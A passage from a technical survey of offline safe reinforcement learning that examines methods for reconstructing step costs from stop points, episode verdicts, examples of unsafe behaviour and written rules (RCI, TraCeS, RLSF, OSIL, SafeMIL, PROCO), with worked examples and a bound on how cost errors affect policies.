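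This holds however bad the predictions are. A network that always predicts 0 gives costs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the same as the stop label. One that always predicts 1 puts the whole cost on the first step of every episode and subtracts it at the end of the safe ones. Both meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem is no evidence that the costs fall on the right steps. Gelo and colleagues accept this, and argue that the benefit is practical because a critic learns more easily from costs throughout an episode than from a single cost at the end.

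The guarantee does not extend to the new policy's own trajectories, which have no labels. Suppose the new policy repeats the first three steps of the example and then brakes harder than any logged driver. The network was not trained on such braking, and its prediction falls only from 0.7 to 0.6. If the episode is safe, its step costs should sum to 0, but without a label to correct them, they sum to 0.6.

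Discounting breaks the equality even on labelled trajectories. Gelo and colleagues define the total cost with a discount factor below 1, but their proofs add up undiscounted costs. With a factor of 0.9, the costs (0, 1) have a discounted total of 0.9, while (0.5, 0.5) have 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. The gap can be much larger in a long episode. With a factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 0.37 at step 100, but as 1 if the network moves it to step 1. Moving positive costs to earlier steps therefore makes the constraint stricter than intended. RUDDER avoids this by setting the factor to 1.

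RCI's formula is a version of potential shaping in which the potential Φ is the network's prediction, set to zero at the end of the episode. Multiplying the later potential by the discount factor, as the discounted form of shaping does, corrects the formula. In the two-step example, where the prediction after the first step is 0.5, the costs become 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their discounted total is 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the correct value.

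The redistributed cost also depends on the history. Closing in on another car might receive a cost of 0.5 in an episode where the network had predicted no trouble and 0.1 in one where it had already predicted a stop. The theorem's definition treats the cost as a function of the current state and action alone, but the differencing formula does not guarantee this. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that an ideal redistribution generally depends on the past, and that the standard equation for training critics then fails. BCQ's cost critic does not receive the history, so it learns an average over the histories in the log. That average may be wrong for a new policy that reaches the same state by other routes.

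Like any potential shaping, redistribution changes the remaining cost partway through an episode, which affects CPQ's mask. In the four-step example, the remaining cost at step 4 is 1 under the stop label and 0.3 after redistribution. With a budget of 0.5, CPQ would reject the step under the stop label but accept it after redistribution, although Gelo and colleagues suggest that CPQ could replace BCQ without modification.

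The credit is also statistical, not causal, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge, because the prediction depends on what the logged drivers usually did next. If most drivers who closed to 16 metres went on to tailgate, closing to 16 metres gets a high cost, even for a policy that would brake immediately afterwards.

### Tests on a highway and a robot arm

The tests used two simulators with 5,000 logged episodes each. HighwayEnv simulates driving in traffic, and the automatic monitor stopped an episode when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In Safe-FetchReach, a robot arm reaches for targets, and the monitor stopped an episode when the gripper entered a spherical hazard zone. The logs came from policies that had learned to maximise reward without regard for safety, but for the main highway test, Gelo and colleagues mixed these episodes equally with episodes of random actions.

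Three baselines used the same BCQ algorithm. Reward-Only ignored costs, and Sparse used the stop label unchanged. Hazard added the outputs of two classifiers, one predicting whether a step appears in any unsafe trajectory and one predicting whether it is the stopping point.

RCI had the lowest violation rates in both simulators. Gelo and colleagues show the rates only in charts and describe the reduction as roughly fivefold, but they don't name the baseline. On the highway, RCI also reduced violations when the log came only from reward-seeking policies or only from random actions. Its reward did not differ significantly from that of Reward-Only (p = 0.35). However, with five training runs per method, a difference had to exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant, so RCI may still have lost a moderate amount of reward.

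The way policies were selected is a more serious problem for a method meant for fixed logs. For each method, Gelo and colleagues trained three policies at each of five budgets and reported whichever of the 15 had the fewest violations over 1,000 new simulator episodes, scored with the true safety labels. Someone with only a log could not select a policy this way. Every baseline had the same advantage, but picking the best result helps most when a method's policies vary a lot, so the comparison may still favour one method over another.

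The five budgets are also puzzling. They are given as the 10th to 50th percentiles of the episodes' total costs, but each total is either 0 or 1, so these percentiles can take at most two values. A budget of 1 would permit a stop in every episode. The charts show the robot arm behaving in three distinct ways at three budgets, so the percentiles probably refer to some other cost figure.

Gelo and colleagues also ran two tests on the highway with wrong labels. In one, they moved the stop points by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the other, they flipped the labels of 20% of the episodes and gave each episode falsely labelled unsafe a random stop point. Violation rates rose less for RCI than for Sparse and Hazard, which Gelo and colleagues attribute to the smoothing effect of the sequence model. This is easy to believe for moved stop points, because the network predicts whether a stop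 occurs, and moving the stop doesn't change that label.

When a label has been flipped, the correction at the last step works against the smoothing, because making the costs agree exactly with the labels also preserves the labels' errors. Suppose the network identifies a dangerous drive and predicts 0.7 just before the violation, but the label has been flipped to safe. The formula then gives the violating step a cost of −0.7, which rewards the event the policy should avoid. RCI still did better than the baselines, but a version without the correction would be worth testing on noisy labels.

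### Credits that multiply

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, which first appeared in 2025 under a different title, divide up a probability instead of a total. They assume that a violation is irreversible, so an episode that has become unsafe stays unsafe. A recurrent network reads the trajectory and gives each step a credit p_t between 0 and 1. The credits multiply to the predicted probability that no violation has yet occurred:

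$$\Pr[\text{no violation by step } t]=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_t .$$

A credit near 1 means that the step hardly changed this probability, and a credit near 0 means that the step made a violation much more likely. Constrained algorithms need costs that can be summed over steps, so the step cost is −ln p_t. The next table applies this to the earlier drive, treating each of the network's four predictions as the probability of a violation so far.

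| Step | Probability of no violation yet | Credit | Step cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.10 |

Step 4 now has the highest cost, while RCI gave the highest to step 3. The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 is larger in absolute terms, but the drop from 0.3 to 0.1 is proportionally larger. The costs also cannot be negative, because the probability of having avoided a violation can never rise.

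TraCeS needs neither the true costs nor the budget behind the labels. The user chooses the share of episodes that should be acceptable, such as 90%. To turn this into a standard constraint, Low and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is then enough to require

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t -\ln p_t\Big]\le -\ln 0.9\approx 0.105 .$$

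This can be much stricter than the 90% target. Suppose the network assigns 99 out of 100 episodes a probability of 1 of being safe, and the other a probability of 1 in 100,000. That one episode has a cost of 11.5, which raises the average to 0.115, so the policy fails even though 99% of its episodes are acceptable. The inequality guarantees the target only if the network's predictions are right for the new policy's episodes.

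The policy and the cost critic also take the recurrent network's summary of the past as input. The policy can therefore choose different actions in the same state after different histories, as it should for the two patients who have had different numbers of doses. The policy in RCI does not take a summary of the past as input.

In the main tests, TraCeS received more than one label per episode. The simulators assigned a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, and an episode became a violation once its total cost exceeded 25. Every 20 steps in most tasks, and every 5 in the rest, a label indicated whether the episode had become a violation. Because a violation can't be undone, these labels locate when it occurred to within 20 or 5 steps, much like stop feedback with an imprecise stop time.

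The learned costs tend to peak around the step where the total passes 25. Each of the 25 unsafe steps before it added just as much to the true total, so the peak marks where the trajectory's label changes to unsafe rather than where the cost arose. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as surrogates for control and don't claim to recover the true costs.

With 5,000 episodes, each labelled only once at the end, TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on two of four tasks. The average cost was 26.6 on a third task and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. End-of-episode labels can therefore be enough on some tasks, but the main results depend on the extra labels during the episode.

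TraCeS is also less robust to wrong labels than the paper suggests. The paper describes costs as near or below the limit with up to 10% of the labels wrong. But in the test with 1,000 labelled episodes, the cost on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, rose from 18.0 with clean labels to 33.9 with 5% wrong. With 20% wrong, costs exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks and reached 49.0 on Hopper.

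### Copying a verdict onto every step

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), which starts from an evaluator's labels on segments. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The method assumes that every step is either safe or unsafe and that the budget is known.

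The natural model multiplies the probabilities that each step is safe, as TraCeS does. Chirra and colleagues found this hard to train on long segments because the product collapses towards zero. Even if every step is safe with probability 0.9, the product over 500 steps is about 10⁻²³. They therefore copy the segment's verdict onto each of its steps and train an ordinary classifier on these noisy labels. If a kind of step occurs N_safe times in safe segments and N_unsafe times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its probability of being safe is

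$$p(s,a)=\frac{N_{\text{safe}}}{N_{\text{safe}}+N_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

and a step gets a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

Suppose 100 clips of motorway driving each contain one stretch of steady driving, and 70 of them also contain a near miss. The near miss never occurs in a safe clip, so its estimate is 0 and its cost is correctly 1. Steady driving has an estimate of 0.3, so it also gets a cost of 1, although it is harmless. If only 40 clips contained a near miss, the estimate for steady driving would be 0.6 and its cost would be 0. The mistake comes from copying each clip's label to every step in it. Under the product model, the near misses would explain every unsafe clip, and steady driving would count as safe.

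These mistakes never make the estimated cost too low if the verdicts are right and the labelled data include every step that the policy takes, because every truly unsafe step then gets a cost of 1. A policy that meets the budget under the estimate therefore also meets it under the true costs. RCI and TraCeS have no comparable guarantee. However, the method is too cautious, and only segments of one step are certain to fix this. Chirra and colleagues also tried adding a constant to the budget to compensate. This raised the reward on a task where a car drives in circles, but the guarantee fails if the constant is larger than the overestimate.

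Many of the experiments used one-step segments, which amounts to labelling every step. Chirra and colleagues chose this for the driving tasks because the untrained policy was so unsafe that every longer segment would have been unsafe, and for robots that reach goals or push objects because contact with small obstacles is very brief. In the remaining tasks, one label covered a whole episode. In three of these, robots ran under a speed limit. RLSF's policies broke the limit in at most 0.3% of steps and earned 76% to 94% of the reward of the best run with true costs. On the circling car task, they earned only 65%.

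Cost functions learned from one robot's labels can also be used to train another robot. Chirra and colleagues learned costs for a simple point-shaped robot, using only inputs about its surroundings, and then trained a four-legged robot on them. In a task with a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true costs. It needed no further labels but earned somewhat less reward.

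### New labels, assumptions and results

During training, TraCeS and RLSF collect labels for only some of the new episodes. RLSF selects a trajectory for labeling when it contains enough states that the evaluator has not seen before. TraCeS selects those whose predicted total cost is most uncertain relative to its average.

| | RCI | TraCeS | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | stop point of each episode | whether a violation has occurred yet, at one or more points | whether a segment contains an unsafe step |
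| New labels during training | no | yes | yes |
| Budget | chosen by the user | unknown; the user sets a share of acceptable episodes | known |
| Main assumption | the predictions hold for the new policy | violations are irreversible | every step is either safe or unsafe |
| Typical error | cost on steps that merely predict a stop | cost concentrated where the verdict changes | harmless steps counted as unsafe |

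Neither credit rule strictly needs new labels. Low and colleagues first trained their network on existing offline safety data, where it classified 89% to 97% of held-out trajectories correctly, and an offline algorithm could use its costs. But they then trained their policies online and retrained the network on the episodes those policies produced. Their results therefore do not show how TraCeS would perform with a fixed log, where nobody could correct the network as the policy moved away from the data.

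Low and colleagues compared the two online methods on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. TraCeS kept the average cost within the limit on all eight, and RLSF on seven. TraCeS earned more reward on six and used fewer labelled trajectories on six, even though only RLSF was given the limit. TraCeS also met the limit on four further tasks that RLSF's software did not support. PPO-Lagrangian, an online method with access to the true costs, exceeded the limit on five of the twelve tasks. These failures are due more to unstable multipliers than to the quality of the costs, so they are not evidence that learned costs are better than true ones.

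The comparison with RLSF is flawed because Low and colleagues gave it the same labels as TraCeS, which indicate whether the running total has passed the limit. Chirra and colleagues designed RLSF for labels that indicate whether a segment contains an unsafe step. If RLSF copies an "over the limit" label onto later steps, it can mark harmless driving as unsafe, and it can mark costly steps as safe if they occur before the total passes the limit. Its results might have been better with the labels it was designed for.

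Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person watched the two-legged runner and judged whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method trained on 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs. Over 30 test episodes per method, the runner stayed upright in 20 with TraCeS and 15 with RLSF. The difference is too small to rank the methods, but this is the only one of these experiments with labels from a person instead of a simulator.

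## Learning a cost function from examples of unsafe behaviour

Stop points and episode verdicts identify both safe and unsafe episodes, but many organisations have labels only for some unsafe ones. A fleet operator, for example, may have recordings of fifty reported near misses and thousands of hours of driving that nobody has reviewed. The unreviewed recordings can't serve as safe examples, because some of them may be as dangerous as the reported ones.

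*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) uses the difference between two such sets to derive a cost for every step. The data contain neither costs nor rewards. The method assumes that nearly all the trajectories earn a high reward but vary in safety, so the policy can learn the task by imitation and needs the cost only to decide which behaviour not to imitate.

### From two sets of trajectories to a policy

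OSIL works with clips of five consecutive steps. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each state and action into a vector z of length 1, and a linear model turns the vector into a cost between 0 and 1. Two losses train both parts together. The contrastive loss keeps the steps of one clip close together:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}=-\sum_t\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{t'\neq t}\ln\frac{\exp(z_t^{\top}z_{t'}/\eta)}{\sum_k\exp(z_t^{\top}z_k/\eta)} .$$

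t′ runs over the other steps of the same clip, k runs over the steps of all clips in the batch, and H is the clip length. The loss is low when vectors within a clip point in similar directions and vectors from different clips do not. With η = 0.1, a step with a similarity of 0.9 counts e⁴, or about 55, times as much as one with 0.5. Steps with similar vectors receive similar costs, so this loss builds in the assumption that costs change gradually from one step to the next.

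The comparison loss pushes the total cost of a bad clip above that of an unlabelled one. It equals −ln p, where p is the Bradley–Terry probability (with β = 1) that the bad clip has the higher total cost.

Some of these comparisons are wrong, because an unlabelled clip can be the more dangerous of the two. Burnwal and colleagues treat every comparison as correct and rely on bad trajectories to have a higher cost on average.

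A cost critic then learns by bootstrapping on the unlabelled log, with the learned cost in place of a logged one. The policy minimises

$$-\,\mathbb E\big[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big] .$$

The first term is behaviour cloning, and the second penalises actions with a high predicted cost. Cloning stands in for the missing reward, since a theorem bounds how much reward the policy can lose by departing from the logged behaviour. The bound supports staying close to that behaviour, but it is too loose to give a useful estimate of the reward because it multiplies the largest departure by a factor that includes 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

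The weight λ rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the logged ones. If the difference is 1, λ is e (about 2.7) times its base value. The rule doesn't include a cost budget, so someone who needs an average cost of at most 25 would have to tune the base value and check the result against true costs, which are missing.

### How harmless steps acquire a cost

The comparison loss sees only totals. If each kind of step has its own cost, one training update changes the cost of step x by

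$$\text{learning rate}\times(1-p)\times\big(n_N(x)-n_U(x)\big),$$

where n_N(x) and n_U(x) count how often x occurs in the bad clip and the unlabelled one. Whether x did any harm plays no part. Suppose a driver tailgates in the fast lane, every cost starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. Both clips then have a total of 2.5, so p = 0.5.

| Kind of step | In the bad clip | In the unlabelled clip | Change in cost |
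|---|---|---|---|
| Tailgating | 1 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Fast lane, safe distance | 3 | 1 | +0.10 |
| Slow lane, safe distance | 1 | 4 | −0.15 |

Driving in the fast lane at a safe distance is harmless, but its cost rises twice as fast as the cost of tailgating. If unlabelled clips contained three such steps on average, the increases and decreases would roughly cancel. A harmless step therefore keeps a low cost only if it is about as common in the unlabelled data as in the bad set. The contrastive loss can't correct this error and may worsen it, because it gives the tailgating step and its harmless neighbours similar vectors.

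### Results, and a comparison with the true costs

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six DSRL tasks, three with running robots under a speed limit and three with a small robot that circles, reaches goals or presses buttons. For each task they drew 50 bad trajectories from the highest-cost 30% with above-half reward. The unlabelled set contained every trajectory with above-half reward. OSIL's policies came close to the safety of CDT trained on true rewards and costs, and their average cost across the tasks was lower than the best rival's by a factor of nearly 2.8. These costs are relative to CDT's, so they don't show whether a policy met any particular budget.

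The paper also compares each unlabelled trajectory's total learned cost with its true total cost. Separately, it trains the same algorithm on the true costs and compares the resulting policy with the one trained on learned costs.

| Task | Mean cost, bad set | Mean cost, unlabelled set | Gap | Totals recovered? | Policy trained on true costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, speed limit | 616 | 125 | 491 | yes | nearly the same |
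| Ant, speed limit | 460 | 122 | 338 | yes | nearly the same |
| Point-Circle2 | 248 | 130 | 118 | yes | better |
| Point-Button1 | 169 | 85 | 84 | partly | more reward |
| Point-Goal1 | 84 | 39 | 45 | partly | more reward |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 155 | 110 | 45 | partly | nearly the same |

Burnwal and colleagues conclude that the model recovers the true cost function in most environments, which is more than the tests support. The predicted total costs match the true totals in only three of the six tasks, and on trajectories used to train the model. Matching totals also do not imply matching step costs. On Point-Circle2 the totals match, but the true costs still produce a better policy than the predicted ones. Wrong step costs would explain this, although a difference in the scale of the costs could have the same effect. On Swimmer the predicted totals are imperfect, but the policy is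 as good as the one produced with true costs.

On Point-Circle2, results worsened gradually as the bad set shrank from 50 trajectories to 20, 10 and 5, though OSIL still outperformed the other methods. A label-noise test on the same task replaced 10%, 20% or 50% of the bad set with random trajectories from the unlabelled set. Costs rose with the noise, but OSIL still performed best at 20%. Random replacement is a mild kind of error because the replacements have the same average cost as the unlabelled set, so 20% noise only narrows the gap in average cost between the two sets from 118 to about 94. If annotators instead reported every overtaking of a lorry as dangerous, the errors would be systematic, and the model would learn a cost for overtaking lorries.

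Burnwal and colleagues also added low-reward trajectories to the bad set on Point-Circle2 and Point-Goal1, and allowed them in the unlabelled set too. No algorithm learned a safe policy from this data. A robot can fail at a task in many ways, and the few remaining high-cost examples were too scattered to show what was unsafe.

### Why recovery can succeed without a guarantee

In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) call recovering costs from demonstrations inherently ill-posed because many cost functions are admissible. OSIL's better results are consistent with this because they depend on the data having a favourable structure.

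The size of the cost gap partly explains where OSIL recovered the totals, since it did so in exactly the three tasks with the largest gaps. In the bad Walker2d trajectories, the average cost is 616 in at most 1,000 steps, so if each violation costs 1, at least about 62% of the steps are violations. Labelling every step in them unsafe would be right more often than not. In Point-Goal1 the share is only about 8% in full-length episodes, and most of what distinguishes a bad clip may be harmless. A running robot also observes its own speed, so a network can easily represent the true rule. Six tasks are too few to separate these influences.

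The other part concerns the unlabelled mixture. Let d_N(x) be the share of steps of kind x in bad trajectories, d_S(x) the share in safe ones, and q the proportion of bad behaviour in the unlabelled data. Then d_U = (1 − q) d_S + q d_N, and dividing by d_N gives

$$\frac{d_U(x)}{d_N(x)}=(1-q)\,\frac{d_S(x)}{d_N(x)}+q .$$

The ratio on the left, which a classifier can estimate from the available data, increases with the ratio on the right. Comparing bad trajectories with an unlabelled mixture therefore ranks steps in the same order as comparing them with purely safe ones, even when q is unknown. Seo and colleagues derive the corresponding result for a labelled set of safe examples. Suppose sharp braking makes up 6% of the steps in bad drives and 2% in safe ones, and half the unlabelled steps come from bad drives. Sharp braking then makes up 4% of the unlabelled steps, so d_U/d_N is 0.67, compared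 with 1 for a step that is equally common in bad and safe drives.

This shows that a contaminated unlabelled set does not necessarily spoil the ranking. But steps are ranked by how typical they are of bad trajectories, so the warehouse robot's horn, which sounds at every contact, would still rank as high as the contact itself.

### Bags of trajectories

An earlier method by the same group averages out the wrong comparisons. It borrows from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels apply to bags of items rather than to individual items. In the standard version, a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. For example, a bunch of keys opens a door if one of them fits, and the learner has to work out from many bunches which key fits.

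The obvious translation would make each trajectory a bag and its steps the items, with an unsafe step as the positive item. RLSF's segment labels have this form. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, go one level higher and put K whole trajectories into a bag. The positive item is a safe trajectory. A bag drawn from the bad set contains none, while a bag drawn from the unlabelled set contains at least one with probability

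$$1-q^{K} .$$

SafeMIL adds up a learned step cost along each trajectory and averages the totals in each bag of K trajectories. It trains the cost with a Bradley–Terry loss so that the bad bag has a higher average than the unlabelled bag. If 95% of the unlabelled trajectories are bad, the probability that an unlabelled bag contains at least one trajectory that is not bad is 34% for K = 8 and 99.9% for K = 128.

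The accompanying theorem states that the bad bag has the higher average with the same probability, 1 − q^K, provided that bad trajectories have similar costs. The costs must be very similar for this to hold. If bad trajectories cost 200 on average and safe ones 10, a single safe trajectory in a bag of 128 lowers the average by only 1.5. If the bad trajectories' costs have a standard deviation of 50, the averages of two bags of bad trajectories would differ by about 6 by chance. In practice the method relies on a larger difference between the bags. If half the unlabelled trajectories are safe, the averages differ by 95 and the comparison is almost never wrong.

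Averaging removes wrong comparisons but also removes detail. As bags grow, every comparison ends up being between the same two averages. If every kind of step had its own cost between 0 and 1, the loss would then be lowest when steps more common in the bad set had a cost of 1 and steps less common there had a cost of 0. Even harmless driving in the fast lane would get a cost of 1 if it were more common in the bad set. An experiment on the Swimmer task is consistent with this. SafeMIL normally uses clips of 5 or 10 steps, but with bags of 128, safety stayed about the same when clips were a single step. With single-step clips, the method ignores the order of events in a trajectory and classifies steps by the set they came from.

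In SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues use the learned costs to weight trajectories for behaviour cloning. Each unlabelled trajectory gets the weight exp(−C/β), where C is its total learned cost and β = 0.5, so a trajectory with a total of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a total of 3. Because the weight depends only on the total, errors in step costs that cancel within a trajectory do not affect it. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each step by one minus its cost, and found similar safety and reward on the two tasks they tested. Haroon and Fleming, by contrast, found that weighting single steps failed.

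The tests used the same six tasks, with 50 bad and 200 unlabelled trajectories. The next table shows the average cost minus that of COptiDICE, which had the true rewards and costs. T-REX-WBC compares single clips and weights single steps.

| Task | Plain cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
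| Point-Circle2 | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point-Goal1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point-Button1 | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was much safer on the running tasks, where it earned 87% to 99% of COptiDICE's reward. On Point-Circle2, its excess cost was eight times that of T-REX-WBC. The headline figure, that SafeMIL is 3.7 times better than the best rival, is the median of six ratios that range from 0.12 to 30. These ratios also depend heavily on the reference cost subtracted to calculate the excess. On Point-Button1, even plain cloning was safer than COptiDICE, so an excess cost near zero doesn't mean that a policy is safe. Some episodes were also much worse than the average. On Swimmer, SafeMIL's excess cost was 10 overall but 56 in the worst fifth of episodes.

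### Subtracting the bad behaviour

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, skips the cost function. It estimates the distribution of safe behaviour by subtraction,

$$d_S(x)=\frac{d_U(x)-q\,d_N(x)}{1-q},$$

and then clones the unlabelled steps with weights based on d_S/d_U. In the braking example this gives (4% − 3%)/0.5 = 2%, the correct share. The formula needs a value for q, and Seo and colleagues note that such proportions are notoriously hard to identify. With q = 0.7 instead of 0.5, the estimated share of braking would be negative.

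The subtraction also assumes that every unlabelled trajectory is either low-cost or high-cost like the bad examples. Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of trajectories with costs of 10, 100 and 200, and the bad set resembles those with a cost of 200. Removing these leaves an average cost of 55, and the policy would imitate the trajectories with a cost of 100 as if they were safe. OSIL does not divide the unlabelled trajectories into low-cost and high-cost groups.

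Burnwal and colleagues suggest that this assumption is why SafeDICE did little better than plain cloning in most of their OSIL tests, but it can't be the whole reason. For the SafeMIL tests, they built the unlabelled set only from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the high-reward data, which is exactly the division SafeDICE assumes. SafeDICE still gained little or nothing over cloning on four of the six tasks (see the table above).

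Another weakness of all these methods is that the small bad set must contain an example of every mistake the policy might make. Using safe examples instead can rule out mistakes that nobody has demonstrated, but it also rules out harmless behaviour missing from the examples. DexDICE uses 10 safe and 10 high-reward trajectories alongside the unlabelled log. It imitates the high-reward trajectories only where their steps resemble the safe ones, and it stayed within the cost limit on 31 of 38 DSRL tasks. Seo and colleagues also converted the same information into step rewards and costs of 0 or 1 for existing algorithms. With these labels, CDT met the limit on 20 tasks, while a version of FISOR that received only the costs met it on 4.

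### Costs from a written rule

Some logs contain no unsafe examples because a supervisor always intervened in time. Suppose engineers use an emergency barrier to stop the car in every test run when it is 12.5 metres from the lorry and still travelling at 15 metres per second. The log contains no collisions, so every cost is 0, and a cost critic learns to predict zero cost for every state, including those from which a collision was inevitable without the barrier.

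Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill this gap with a written description of the constraint. Their method, PROCO, uses a language model to turn this description and an explanation of each number in the robot's observations into a short program that labels a state safe or unsafe. The program should be stricter than the constraint, so that it also flags states close to a violation. PROCO checks that the program flags all of 100 real unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the states in the safe log. If the program fails, PROCO returns the result to the language model for another attempt, up to ten times.

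One rule forbids a robot from coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The first program used limits of 0.30 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, and flagged 2% of the safe states. The second used 0.60 and 0.75 and flagged 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.60 and passed. The final limits therefore depend on how often the logged robot was near obstacles, and another log could produce different limits from the same rule.

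PROCO also trains a group of networks on the log to predict the next state. Starting from logged states, it simulates the current policy's actions with added noise and keeps the simulated paths that the program flags as unsafe. It adds these paths to the training data for a feasibility critic like those described earlier, which scores a state by its worst future moment. In the lorry example, one simulated second from the last logged state ends in a collision. The critic can then pass this violation back to the state 30 metres away, because the log contains the step from that state to the last logged one. The reward critic and the policy train only on real data.

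Xue and colleagues removed the unsafe data from the 17 test tasks. Costs are divided by 10, and an average of at most 1 counts as safe. Adding PROCO to FISOR cut its average cost from 10.70 to 0.60 and raised the number of tasks on which it was safe from 0 to 15. The average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the highest reward in the data. On six tasks the reward was 0.03 or less, so some of this safety came from hardly doing the task.

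PROCO also used the 100 unsafe samples, so it didn't rely on the written rule alone. Without either check on the program, the average cost was 1.45 and only 8 of the 17 tasks were safe. The written rule must refer to quantities in the observations, and PROCO can't yet handle images. It suits a rule about distance or speed better than a driving instructor's judgement that a drive was dangerous. The simulators' cost functions are mostly rules about quantities like distance and speed, which makes these tasks a favourable test.

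PROCO is most sensitive to how far ahead it simulates. The main results use a single step, which gives an average cost of 0.60. The average rose to 0.87 with two steps and 4.41 with five. The increase came from the navigation tasks, where the next sensor readings are hard to predict and errors accumulate from step to step. The cost reached 13.28 on one task where a car-like robot presses buttons. All five speed-limit tasks stayed safe with five simulated steps, because the networks predict the motion of those robots more accurately.

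## How errors in reconstructed costs reach the policy

PROCO's policies became less safe when it simulated five steps ahead, because small prediction errors added up. Errors in a reconstructed cost column can add up over hundreds of steps, and the policy chooses its actions based on the resulting total.

Suppose a log contains motorway drives of 1,000 steps each. A step truly costs 1 whenever the gap ahead is under 10 metres, and the budget is 20. Annotators have labelled only whole drives, and a cost model estimates the step costs from their verdicts. Many drives with gaps of 8 to 10 metres received the verdict "safe", so the model gives those steps a cost of 0.5. The error then passes through four stages:

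1. The cost model writes 0.5 instead of 1 on every step with a gap of 8 to 10 metres.
2. The cost critic adds these numbers up by bootstrapping. For a policy that spends 40 steps per drive at such gaps, it predicts a total of 20, although the true total is 40.
3. The multiplier responds to the difference between the predicted cost and the budget. Both are 20, so it stops rising.
4. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost. With λ = 2, a step at 9 metres costs it 1 unit of reward instead of 2, so it closes up whenever that gains more than 1.

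The last stage makes the error more common. If the logged drivers spent 10 steps per drive at these gaps, the new policy spends 40, because the costs there are too low.

The multiplier cannot correct a wrong cost model, because the model is its only source of information. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle both images and text, uses the update

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C ,$$

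where J_C is a moving average of the cost model's outputs and a value above zero means too much harm. If the model underestimates harm enough to make J_C negative, λ falls even while the true harm is rising. Similarly, if a cost model halves every cost, training can meet the budget in the model's units while the policy incurs twice the budget in true cost.

### A bound on the error

How large the error in a policy's total cost can become follows from a standard identity, which Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state for rewards. For a cost c it is

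$$J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}[c(s,a)] .$$

J_c(π) is the expected discounted total cost of policy π, and d^π(s, a) is the share of its steps, with later ones counting for less, in which it takes action a in state s. Write ĉ for the reconstructed cost. Subtracting the same identity for ĉ gives the exact error:

$$J_c(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[c-\hat c] .$$

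This average runs over the new policy's steps, but only the logged steps are available. Moving the average to the data distribution μ multiplies each step's weight by d^π(s, a)/μ(s, a). The largest value of this ratio is the coverage ratio C(π), the discounted version of the concentrability used earlier. With absolute values, so that positive and negative errors cannot cancel, the result is

$$|J_c(\pi)-J_{\hat c}(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu\!\left[\frac{d^\pi}{\mu}\,|c-\hat c|\right]\;\le\;\frac{C(\pi)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu|c-\hat c| .$$

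The error is therefore at most the coverage ratio times the mean absolute cost error on the data, divided by 1 − γ. Without discounting, the number of steps T replaces 1/(1 − γ).

Suppose the policy visits the same steps as the log, so that the coverage ratio is 1, and the model underestimates the cost by an average of 0.02 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the underestimate adds up to 20. If the budget is also 20, a policy whose predicted cost just meets the budget has a true cost of 40, twice what is allowed. The error is easy to miss in a check of individual steps because 0.02 is small compared with the cost of a violation, which is 1.

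A low average error is even less reassuring when costs are rare. Suppose 1% of the logged steps cost 1, the rest cost 0, and the model predicts 0 for every step. The model is right on 99% of the steps and has a mean absolute error of 0.01. A policy that takes only the costly steps has a coverage ratio of 100. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. This equals the actual error, because the policy's true discounted cost is 100 and its predicted cost is 0.

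In other cases the bound is much too large. Moving a cost of 1 from step 4 to step 1 of the five-step driving log changes two of the five costs by 1, a mean absolute error of 0.4. The bound allows an error of 2 in the total, but the total hasn't changed. Potential shaping produces this kind of harmless error. Such errors don't affect the bound by Jia and colleagues, which measures errors in trajectory totals, so it is the better guide for methods that fit those totals.

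### Underestimates, overestimates and noise

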